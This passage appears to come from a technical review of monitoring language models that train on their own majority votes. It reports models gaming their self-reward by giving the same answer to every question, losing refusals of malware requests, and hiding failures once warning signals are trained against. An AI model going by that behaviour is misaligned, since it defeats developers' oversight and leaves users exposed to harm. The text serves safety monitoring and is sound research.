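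Lin and colleagues also used gold labels to compare thresholds from 0.10 to 0.50. They found 0.30 best, judging by pass@1 and the ratio of learned to degraded problems, but they warn that settings tuned on one dataset may do worse on another. A developer without labels can compute the flip rate but can't check whether the threshold suits the new questions.

### Forecasts made before training

The kernel forecast described earlier can serve as a warning before training starts. For each question, Hwang and colleagues estimate the chance that the current leading answer will lose. When that chance is near 50 percent, the outcome is still open, and they suggest using labels or extra exploration on that question.

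A confident forecast doesn't show that the leading answer is correct. If the forecast gives a wrong answer a 99 percent chance of locking in, that forecast is probably accurate, and it looks the same as one for a correct answer. The calculation also needs a short, fixed list of possible answers. With ten options, the closed formula takes about a quarter of a second per training run once the program has measured the kernel.

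Ding forecasts whether a whole run will converge on one answer. In the simplest version of the theory, each of N questions has its own parameter, and one shared parameter pushes every answer in the same direction. Each question's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from every question. A larger training set therefore slows the sharpening of individual questions and gives a shared bias more time to grow.

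With two possible answers and three samples per vote, a small shared bias grows while the leading answers have less than about 79 percent of the probability, and shrinks after that. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions,

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² · G),

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter. G depends on how uncertain the questions are at the start, and reaches zero when the leading answers have 79 percent. The constant 2.6 comes from simulations. If λ = 0.1 and each leading answer starts at 62 percent, G is about 0.51 and N_c is about 510. The simulations put the transition at 536. This offers an explanation for the finding that Qwen3-1.7B-Base was stable on 128 DAPO problems and collapsed on 512, although Ding did not measure λ or G in a pretrained language model.

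Ding then tested the forecast on small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The network had to decide whether the first three digits of a six-digit input had a larger sum than the last three. Before reinforcement learning, Ding measured how strongly the questions were coupled and used this to predict which runs would collapse. The area under the ROC curve was 0.87, so a setting that usually collapsed normally got a higher predicted risk than one that didn't.

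The predicted probabilities were much less reliable than the ranking. They fell on the correct side of one half in 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network started so confident that the theory predicted essentially no unstable phase, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The coupling between questions changed during training in some of the other networks, which explains part of the error, but it changed little in this one. A high predicted probability of collapse is therefore a useful warning, but runs with a low one can still collapse.

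He et al. propose a measure called the Model Collapse Step, based on how long a model can train on an intrinsic reward before it collapses. A later collapse suggests that the model's initial confidence matched correctness better, and they report that the measure predicts how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. It helps developers choose a model but doesn't warn of trouble in a run already under way. Models need to be compared under identical settings, because the settings strongly affect when a run collapses.

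Using a fall in accuracy to identify when a model collapses requires correct answers. The paper's training curves show collapse through accuracy on competition problems and agreement between the self-assigned and true rewards, both of which need correct answers. The self-assigned reward can't mark the collapse because it keeps rising. A developer could instead record when the model starts giving the same answer to many unrelated questions, but this would miss gradual declines, and the reported predictions might not hold for this measure.

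### Watching for drift

A fixed behavioural test would detect a model gradually refusing less often, which none of the signals computed on mathematics questions would do. The developer sends the same kinds of request to every checkpoint, with the same sampling settings and grader, and records how often the model behaves as intended. The developer must decide how the model should behave, but doesn't need an answer key for the training questions.

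Evaluators should compare each checkpoint with the starting model as well as with the previous checkpoint. In the earlier example, the refusal rate started at 95 percent and fell by 0.1 percentage points per update. With 400 requests per test, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 1-point drop between checkpoints ten updates apart would look like noise every time. After 50 updates, the rate is 5 points below the starting model's, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors.

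A test of harmful requests also needs harmless ones. A model that has learned to answer everything with stock phrases gives few harmful responses, as some of Khattar and colleagues' runs suggest, and only its responses to harmless requests would show that it is no longer useful. The test prompts must also stay out of the training set. When Khattar and colleagues included jailbreak prompts in training, the votes changed how the models responded to them.

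Comparing a model's internal activations across checkpoints may reveal changes that the test prompts don't bring out. The developer runs the starting model on prompts that encourage a trait and prompts that discourage it, then averages the activations for each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction associated with the trait. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and called the directions persona vectors. At each checkpoint, a program can measure how far the average activations have moved along each direction.

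This method covers only the traits for which someone has built a direction. Activations can also shift without a visible change in behaviour, which causes false alarms. A direction found in the starting model may stop representing the trait as the network changes, and rebuilding it at later checkpoints only partly checks for this. None of the majority-vote experiments described so far used the method, so its value for this kind of training is still a conjecture.

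A developer can also read the model's written reasoning. Rahman and colleagues showed in 2026 that a model can reason soundly and still give a final answer of 0, or give a correct answer that its reasoning does not support. A reviewer therefore has to compare the reasoning with the answer, which requires being able to follow the argument. This comparison does not reveal a shared misconception that leads consistently to the wrong answer. The written reasoning also may not describe how the model reached its answer, because the vote rewards only the answer.

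### Alarms that remain valid after many checks

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the developer runs it at 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one is 64 percent if the tests are independent. Sequential change detection corrects for this. One common tool is a confidence sequence, a series of ranges that has, for example, a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at all checkpoints at once. The developer can then check as often as they like and stop at any time without raising the overall chance of a false alarm above 5 percent.

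In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) applied this method to image classifiers that keep updating themselves on unlabelled images. Their alarm goes off when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. They capped the total chance of a false alarm at 20 percent.

The error on unlabelled images is unknown, so a developer can use the classifier's uncertainty instead, which is 1 minus the probability of its preferred class. Suppose the developer uses labelled images to choose a threshold and flags any image with uncertainty above it. This flags 20 percent of the labelled images, made up of 12 percent that the classifier got wrong and 8 percent that it got right. On the new images, the same threshold flags 45 percent. If correct predictions make up at most 8 points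 of that 45 percent, at least 37 percent of the new predictions are wrong.

The actual assumption is slightly weaker. On average, the threshold may flag more correct predictions than the original 8 percent, but the excess can be no larger than the share of wrong predictions it fails to flag. If this assumption holds and the data are independent, the false-alarm guarantee holds for any kind of change in the images. Checking the assumption requires labels for the new images. Schirmer and colleagues had these labels for their experiments and found that the assumption held in nearly all cases.

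The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. If a model becomes confidently wrong about everything, the threshold may flag nothing, so the lower bound on the error is zero or less and no alarm goes off. To reduce this risk, Schirmer and colleagues reset the threshold at every step by running the updated classifier on the same 1,000 labelled images.

In one test, a very high learning rate made a classifier assign every image to the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. The labelled images probably made detection possible, because the collapsed classifier would get most of them wrong too, so the best threshold would flag nearly everything. On heavily corrupted images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for all the adaptation methods tested. It stayed off where the true error remained within the tolerance. Uncertainty worked poorly for methods that update only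 the classifier's last layer, so those methods needed a different measure.

Averaging the error over all steps since deployment also delays detection. If a model's error is 20 percent for 400 steps and it then gets everything wrong, the average takes another 27 steps to pass 25 percent, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty.

The method would need changes for a language model that trains on its own votes. Such a model often trains on the same questions repeatedly, so its data are not a stream of independent examples. Training also raises confidence most directly on those questions, so a threshold set on separate labelled questions may flag too few errors. The method suits refusal tests better, because the grader's verdict can replace the uncertainty measure. The developer could draw 1,000 new requests at each checkpoint from a large collection such as SALAD-Bench, which has enough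 for about 20 checkpoints. The alarm would then apply to the refusal rate on that kind of request, as the grader measures it.

### When a signal becomes part of the reward

Training against a warning signal can hide a failure without preventing it. Ding added a training bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across questions. In the simplified model, a strong enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, the answers also stayed balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance. Many answers had shifted together in another pattern, unrelated to the task, that produced about half of each answer.

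Suppose balanced answers occur in 95 percent of healthy runs and 5 percent of collapsed runs. Seeing them then multiplies the odds that a run is healthy by 19. If a bonus makes them occur in 99 percent of both kinds of run, seeing them no longer changes the odds, even though the measurement is as accurate as before.

Something similar may have happened to the flip rate in TTRL-Guard. Lin and colleagues report that, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the versions of their method ended with nearly the same pass@1 but had very different flip rates during training. They take the timing as evidence that controlling the flip rate causes the gains. It also shows that, once training responds to the flip rate, a low value no longer means what it did under ordinary voting.

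Using a signal to choose between models has the same effect, but weaker. A developer who trains 20 models and keeps the one with the lowest rate of recurring answers is choosing partly on chance variation in that rate. Developers should therefore have at least one signal that they don't use to compute the reward, tune the settings or choose a checkpoint.

### Three failures as they would appear in the records

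In the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues, a developer without labels would have seen the reward and the KL divergence jump together, the responses get shorter, and the same boxed number appear as the answer to every problem. The repeated number is the strongest of these signs, because a successful run on varied problems would not produce it. If the number first became the majority answer on hard questions, as suggested earlier, it would have started to appear more often before accuracy dropped.

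It is much harder to recognise when a model has locked in a wrong answer with confidence. Suppose the counting question starts with 45 percent of responses giving 27 and 40 percent giving 22. With 64 rollouts, the majority answer would change in about 44 percent of consecutive votes. Then 27 gains a clear lead, the changes stop and its vote share approaches 1. If the starting shares were swapped and 22 won instead, the records could look exactly the same. The developer can still see from them that the question was once contested, which makes it a good candidate for a human to check.

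The self-trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B of Shao and colleagues improved at mathematics and programming, so a developer checking only the usual records would have thought the training had succeeded. But the model had almost stopped refusing requests for malicious software. The choice of behavioural test matters here, because a test using such requests would have made the change unmistakable, while a developer who ran only HarmBench could have dismissed it as noise. The HarmBench score fell by 7 points on 400 requests, which is only about 2.1 standard errors.

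The table summarises which failures each signal can reveal.

| Signal | Same answer everywhere | Confident wrong lock-in | Loss of refusals | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, self-assigned reward | Sudden jump | No | No | Easy questions |
| Readable answers | No | No | No | Change of answer format |
| Length, repetition | Often | No | No | Model drops padding |
| Token entropy | Sometimes | No | No | Useful sharpening |
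| KL divergence | Yes, as an average over questions | No | Only on suitable prompts | New wording or format |
| Recurring final answer | Yes | No | No | Uneven true answers |
| Flip rate | Not specific | Shows a contest, not who is right | No | Correct answer wins a close contest |
| Forecast before training | Ranks the risk, but misses many collapses | Shows which outcomes are open | No | Correct answer wins an open contest |
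| Fixed behavioural test | If it includes ordinary questions | No | Yes | Grader errors |
| Internal representations | Untested | No | Possibly | Shift without a change in behaviour |
| Written reasoning | If compared with the answer | If the reviewer spots the error | Sometimes | Clumsy but valid reasoning |

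## Checks that come from outside the training loop

None of the signals in the table above can show that a confident majority answer is correct. For that, a developer needs information from outside the training loop. Some proposed remedies only change how the model rewards itself, while others add information from an older copy of the model, other models, a proof checker or a few human answers.

### Changing the self-reward

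*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalises weak majorities. As calculated earlier, a weak majority on a hard question can push the model harder than a strong majority on an easy one. The penalty would therefore partly block one likely way for a model to end up answering 1 to every question. It would not penalise a wrong answer that wins 90 percent of the votes.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes EVOL-RL, a method that rewards novel reasoning as well as agreement. It uses a separate embedding model to turn each response's reasoning into a vector. A response scores as novel if its vector differs from those of other responses on the same side of the vote, and from its closest match anywhere in the group. EVOL-RL rescales novelty to between 0 and 1 on each side. Depending on its novelty, a majority response then earns between 0.5 and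 1, and a minority response between −1 and −0.5. The method also adds a bonus for high entropy and allows larger updates towards well-rewarded responses.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training without labels on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct. All figures are percentages.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
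|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary voting | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 | 42.0 |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 17.7 | 35.6 | 15.9 | 37.4 |

Before training, the model solved about 10 of the 30 training problems when given 16 attempts at each. After training with ordinary voting, it solved 5, whether it had one attempt or 16. EVOL-RL avoided this loss and also did much better on the 2025 problems, though the paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for those, 16.4 and 37.9 percent.

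Most of the improvement in this experiment remained without the novelty reward, so the entropy bonus and the larger updates probably caused much of it. The novelty reward mattered more when the model trained on MATH-500, where removing it lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 16.1 to 11.1 percent.

A model can still earn rewards for empty answers when novelty is rewarded. If all the responses to a question end in 1, the program rewards the most unusual text among them. The collapsed DAPO model wrote unrelated words before its boxed 1, which an embedding model might well score as novel. By the published formula, a lone response with a different answer gets the minimum reward of −1, because there are no other responses with that answer to compare it with. Zhou and colleagues prove that a diversity bonus spreads probability over several correct responses, but their proof assumes that the reward identifies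 correct answers, which a majority vote doesn't do.

### Voting twice

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, look for answers that survive when the model becomes less sure of itself. The program samples 16 responses, then makes a temporary copy of the model and takes one training step that lowers the probability of the tokens the copy was most confident about. It samples 16 more responses from the altered copy and discards it. If an answer has a share p₀ in the first sample and p₁ in the second, its score is the harmonic mean

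2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

and the answer with the highest score becomes the label.

Suppose 27 gets 8 of the first 16 votes on the counting question and 22 gets 6. In the second sample, 27 falls to 2 votes and 22 to 5. The scores are 0.20 for 27 and 0.34 for 22, so 22, the correct answer, is chosen despite losing the first vote. Responses with the chosen answer get a reward of 1, those with the original majority answer get 0.5, and the rest get 0.

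The next table shows the average pass@1 over eight benchmarks, in percent, after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary voting | Dual Consensus | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

The gain over ordinary voting is large for Llama and about one point for the Qwen models. The second vote may not be the main cause of the gain. When Du and colleagues went back to ordinary majority labels on Qwen3-8B-Base but kept the rest of the method, the average over five benchmarks fell only from 56.3 to 56.0. The full method leaves the second sample out of training until the votes become more concentrated, and the average fell to 53.4 when they always trained on both samples. They did not compare their method with RESTRAIN,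 whose code was not public.

An answer that never appears in the first sample scores zero regardless of the second, so the method can't correct a question on which the model has become fixed on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the same mistake can dominate both samples. They also had to tune the size of the temporary step for each model, because too large a step ruins the reasoning and too small a step leaves the false majority in place. Without any labels, a developer would struggle to tell which had happened.

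### Starting with easier questions

A developer can also change the training questions instead of the reward. For the stable runs on the easiest third of DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues ranked problems either by the starting model's success rate, which requires gold labels, or by the share of votes for the majority answer, which requires none. Training on either subset gave accuracy comparable to gold-label training on all of DAPO. The rankings came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B but also worked for Qwen3-14B-Base.

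Ranking by votes keeps the questions the model is confident about, including those it is confidently wrong about. It also removes the hard questions, which are the main reason for training without labels.

### Whether the tests were long enough

None of these experiments rules out a later collapse. The runs on easy DAPO problems lasted three passes, or about 1,090 updates at 16 questions each, roughly twice as long as the run on all of DAPO took to peak. But Shafayat and colleagues also saw accuracy collapse on MATH-12K, another fairly easy set, when they trained for more than two passes, or over 1,500 updates.

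Dual Consensus trained for two passes at 128 questions per update, or about 220 updates. Ordinary voting had not collapsed in the reported scores either, so the comparison can't show that the second vote prevents collapse. EVOL-RL has the same problem. Ordinary voting made the models in that study less varied, but they still solved most of the MATH-500 problems, so they had not started giving one answer to everything. A convincing test would use questions on which ordinary voting is known to collapse, and continue well past the point where it does.

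### Labels from a frozen model

A developer can take one vote before training and keep the answers as labels, instead of voting again at every update. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shafayat and colleagues found this more stable than ordinary self-training and about as accurate. They conclude that updating the labels may bring little benefit while adding to the instability.

Wilson and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that labels should come from the current model. At step 20 of their run with Qwen3-4B-Base, they relabelled the model's responses with the untrained model's majority answers. These old labels were almost as accurate as the current ones (33 percent correct, compared with 35 percent), but the update from them contained only 63 percent of the gold component, compared with 98 percent for the current labels. It also pointed about 25 degrees away from the gold direction,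 compared with 14 for the current labels.

Labels of similar accuracy can have such different effects because some wrong labels do more harm than others. The current vote is usually wrong on questions where few responses are correct. If 2 of 16 are correct, gold labels would give those two a total advantage of 1.75, so a wrong label loses little. An old label can be wrong on a question that the model has since learned to answer. If 8 of 16 responses are now correct, gold labels would give them a total advantage of 4, but the old label penalises them instead. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to sharpening, which has concentrated the current model's votes. The explanation given here is one way in which that concentration could matter.

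The two findings are compatible because one concerns a single step and the other a long run. If stored labels move the model 63 percent as far towards the gold update, training needs about 1.6 times as many steps to cover the same distance. But over a long run, stored labels also remove the incentive to give the same answer everywhere. Current labels produce better steps at first, but each step changes the labels used for the next. The 26-step run by Wilson and colleagues was too short to show the long-run effect of these changes. The two teams also used different models and questions.

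Frozen labels also have a disadvantage, because a wrong label is never corrected and every pass through the questions reinforces it. A compromise, which neither team tested, would be to take a new vote occasionally, using only a checkpoint that has passed an outside check.

### Votes across several models

Voting across separately trained models, as in CO-RL (2026), adds information that the model being trained may lack. RLCCF, a version described by He and colleagues, gives more weight to models whose own answers are more consistent. Each model answers a question several times. To score an answer, RLCCF multiplies the number of times each model gave it by the number of times that model gave its most common answer, then adds the results across models.

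The weighting can turn a correct vote into a wrong one. Suppose three models each answer the counting question eight times. The first gives 27 every time. The other two each give 22 five times and scatter their remaining votes. In an ordinary count, 22 wins by 10 votes to 8. With the weighting, 27 scores 64 (8 × 8) and 22 scores only 50 (5 × 5 from each of two models). Since majority-vote training makes a model's answers more consistent whether or not they are right, a model that has learned to repeat a mistake gains influence relative to the others.

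Shared errors, which are common even between models from different companies, limit how accurate any such method can be. If all the models give the same wrong answer to a tenth of the questions, their majority can be right on at most 90 percent, however many models vote. Training could lower this limit, because models that learn from the same pooled votes will tend to adopt each other's answers, including the wrong ones. Keeping at least one voting model out of the training would preserve some disagreement, but only on mistakes that model doesn't share.

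### Proofs and programs

A proof checker can reject an answer even if every model agrees on it. JURY-RL rewards a majority answer only if a proof in Lean confirms it. But someone or something must first translate the question into a formal statement, and Lean doesn't check whether the translation is faithful. A careless translation of the counting question might state that the number of multiples of 6 below 100 plus the number of multiples of 9 below 100 is 27. That statement is true and easy to prove, so its proof would certify the wrong answer.

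Proofs are also hard to find, so a correct answer may go unrewarded. Suppose the majority is right on 60 percent of questions, the system proves half of those answers, and faulty translations let it "prove" 2 percent of the wrong ones. It then rewards answers to 30.8 percent of the questions, and 97 percent of these labels are correct, compared with 60 percent of the raw votes. But the model learns mostly from questions that are easy to formalise. Where the majority is wrong, the check can at best withhold the reward, because it doesn't supply the right answer.

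Running code is a check that takes fewer resources, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for this kind of training. A short program that tests every number from 1 to 99 would return 22 for the counting question. This check removes calculation errors, but not misunderstandings of the question. If the model writes the program itself, it may add the two counts without subtracting the overlap, and the program will then return 27.

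Existing text can also serve as a check. In DuPO, which He and colleagues classify as an external method, a model must reconstruct the original input from its own output, and it is rewarded for the quality of the reconstruction. This works best if the output can't simply contain the input, since a translation system could make reconstruction easy by returning a German text unchanged. Another project, Nemotron-CrossThink, turns questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice problems on subjects such as law and physics. The answers come from outside the model, but they are only as reliable as the web pages.

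### A model that checks itself

Self-verification kept improving performance without the usual collapse. He et al. call their results on external rewards preliminary evidence that such methods can escape the limit set by a model's initial confidence.

The method depends on answers being easier to check than to find. A model can check that 3 solves an equation by substituting it, but to check that 22 numbers meet the condition in the counting question, it has to count them again and may repeat its mistake. Evaluator drift is also a risk unless a separate program does the substitution.

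A verifier checks a model's answers, not the rest of its behaviour. Absolute Zero's rewards came from running code, yet its coding models stopped refusing most requests for malicious software. Even when a verifier covers every training question, the model still needs the behavioural tests described in the previous section.

### A few gold labels, used only for monitoring

A few problems with known answers, far too few to train on, can be enough to detect a decline in accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used them to decide when training on the rest should have stopped. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was near its peak. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on the different sets, so any of them could have been used to choose the stopping point.

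This collapse was easy to detect because it was steep and affected every set. With 174 questions and an accuracy near one half, the standard error is almost 4 percentage points if the model answers each question once, so a fall of 3 points could go unnoticed. The held-out questions must also resemble the ones the developer cares about, because steady accuracy in mathematics is weak evidence of steady accuracy in chemistry.

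Like the other signals, these labels become less informative if the developer trains on them or uses them to choose a checkpoint. A second labelled set, which the developer uses only once, gives a fairer estimate of the chosen model's accuracy.

### How many labelled questions a check needs

Suppose a model should answer at least 80 percent of a certain kind of question correctly, and the developer wants to notice if accuracy has fallen to 70 percent. The developer accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of catching the fall. With one response per question, the usual approximation gives

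n = [(1.645 · √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 · √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. The developer would ask the model 109 questions and raise the alarm if it got 80 or fewer right.

The calculation treats 80 percent as a fixed standard and assumes a single check. Other requirements need more questions:

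| What the check must detect | Labelled questions |
|---|---|
| Fall from 80% to 70%, one check | 109 |
| Fall from 80% to 75%, one check | 419 |
| Fall from 80% to 70%, at any of 20 checks, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm | 228 |
| Fall from 80% to 70%, with the starting accuracy also estimated from a sample | 231 in each of two samples |

The third row divides the 5 percent equally among the 20 checks. The last row assumes that the two samples use different questions. Asking the same questions both times usually takes fewer questions, because their difficulty then affects the comparison less.

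Ruling out rare failures takes many more tests. Suppose the developer wants 95 percent confidence that a model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests of a given kind. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent at n = 2,995, so the developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4,700 tests in total, with no other failures. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

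The bound covers only requests like those in the test. People who try to misuse a model don't choose requests at random, and they can repeat whatever works. Also, if the grader misses a fifth of the failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support a bound of only 1 in 800.

The result applies to only one checkpoint of a self-evolving model, and the next update produces a different model. Repeating the full test at 20 checkpoints would take 60,000 requests. It makes more sense to run a small test at every checkpoint and the full test before release, then stop updating the released model. If the model must keep learning in use, the full test has to be repeated at intervals, and any guarantee covers only the versions tested.

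### When nobody can supply labels

Even when nobody can answer the training questions, a developer can often write similar ones with known answers. For example, someone who multiplies two large prime numbers knows the factors of the product, but a model given only the product may find them very hard to recover. The developer can mix these questions with the real ones and score the model only on the questions with known answers. Some other answers become known later, such as the outcome of an event the model forecast or the result of an experiment it predicted. Both kinds of question provide gold labels without an expert who can solve the original question.

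But constructed questions may differ from real ones in ways that matter, and delayed answers can arrive after the model has made thousands of updates. Easier questions from the same field have a similar weakness, because a model that answers undergraduate chemistry questions correctly may still be wrong about problems that no chemist has solved.

If none of these substitutes is available, monitoring can't show that training has made the answers more accurate. The developer can still test refusals and other behaviour that people know how to judge, watch for the model giving the same answer to unrelated questions, and compare the model with its starting version. Where the two versions disagree, an expert may be able to examine the arguments even if the expert couldn't have produced them. It would be prudent to set a short limit on training in advance and treat the resulting answers as unconfirmed.

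### Stopping, saving and going back

A warning is useful only if the developer has decided what to do about it. Limits are easier to set before training, because developers who have seen the reward rise may want to dismiss a bad result as a fluke. In a run of 1,000 updates with a check every 50, the developer could follow the table by asking the model 228 labelled questions at each check and pausing the run if it answers 165 or fewer correctly. Separate limits would apply to refusals of harmful requests and to useful answers to ordinary ones. Failing any one of these limits should pause training, since a good mathematics score can't make up for lost refusals.

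Early stopping also requires saved checkpoints, because developers can recognise a peak only after accuracy has begun to fall. In the DAPO run, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates. A developer who checked accuracy and saved the model every 50 updates could have gone back to a version near the peak instead of starting again.

The checkpoint just before an alarm may already have drifted. In the earlier example, refusals fell by 0.1 percentage points per update. If the alarm goes off after 50 updates, the checkpoint from update 40 has already lost 4 of the 5 points. The developer should retest the saved checkpoints with a larger sample than the routine checks use, and return to the latest one that clearly meets the standard.

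Restoring the parameters may also leave some of the damage in place. Any questions, labels, notes or tools that the model wrote during the abandoned stretch of training also have to be removed, or they will influence the restored version. The optimiser's running averages of past updates need to match the restored checkpoint. Training may well go wrong in the same way again unless something changes, such as the labels, the questions or the learning rate.

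Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power present this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI applied the term to the training process in the title of a September 2026 post, "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". A safety case for a model that trains on its own votes would have to show why the run is safe enough to continue even though the reward can't reveal when the majority is wrong. It would depend on the outside checks, so it would also need evidence that they work. A developer can get some of that evidence before the run begins by training one small copy of the model to answer 1 to everything and another to comply with harmful requests, then confirming that the planned checks stop both.
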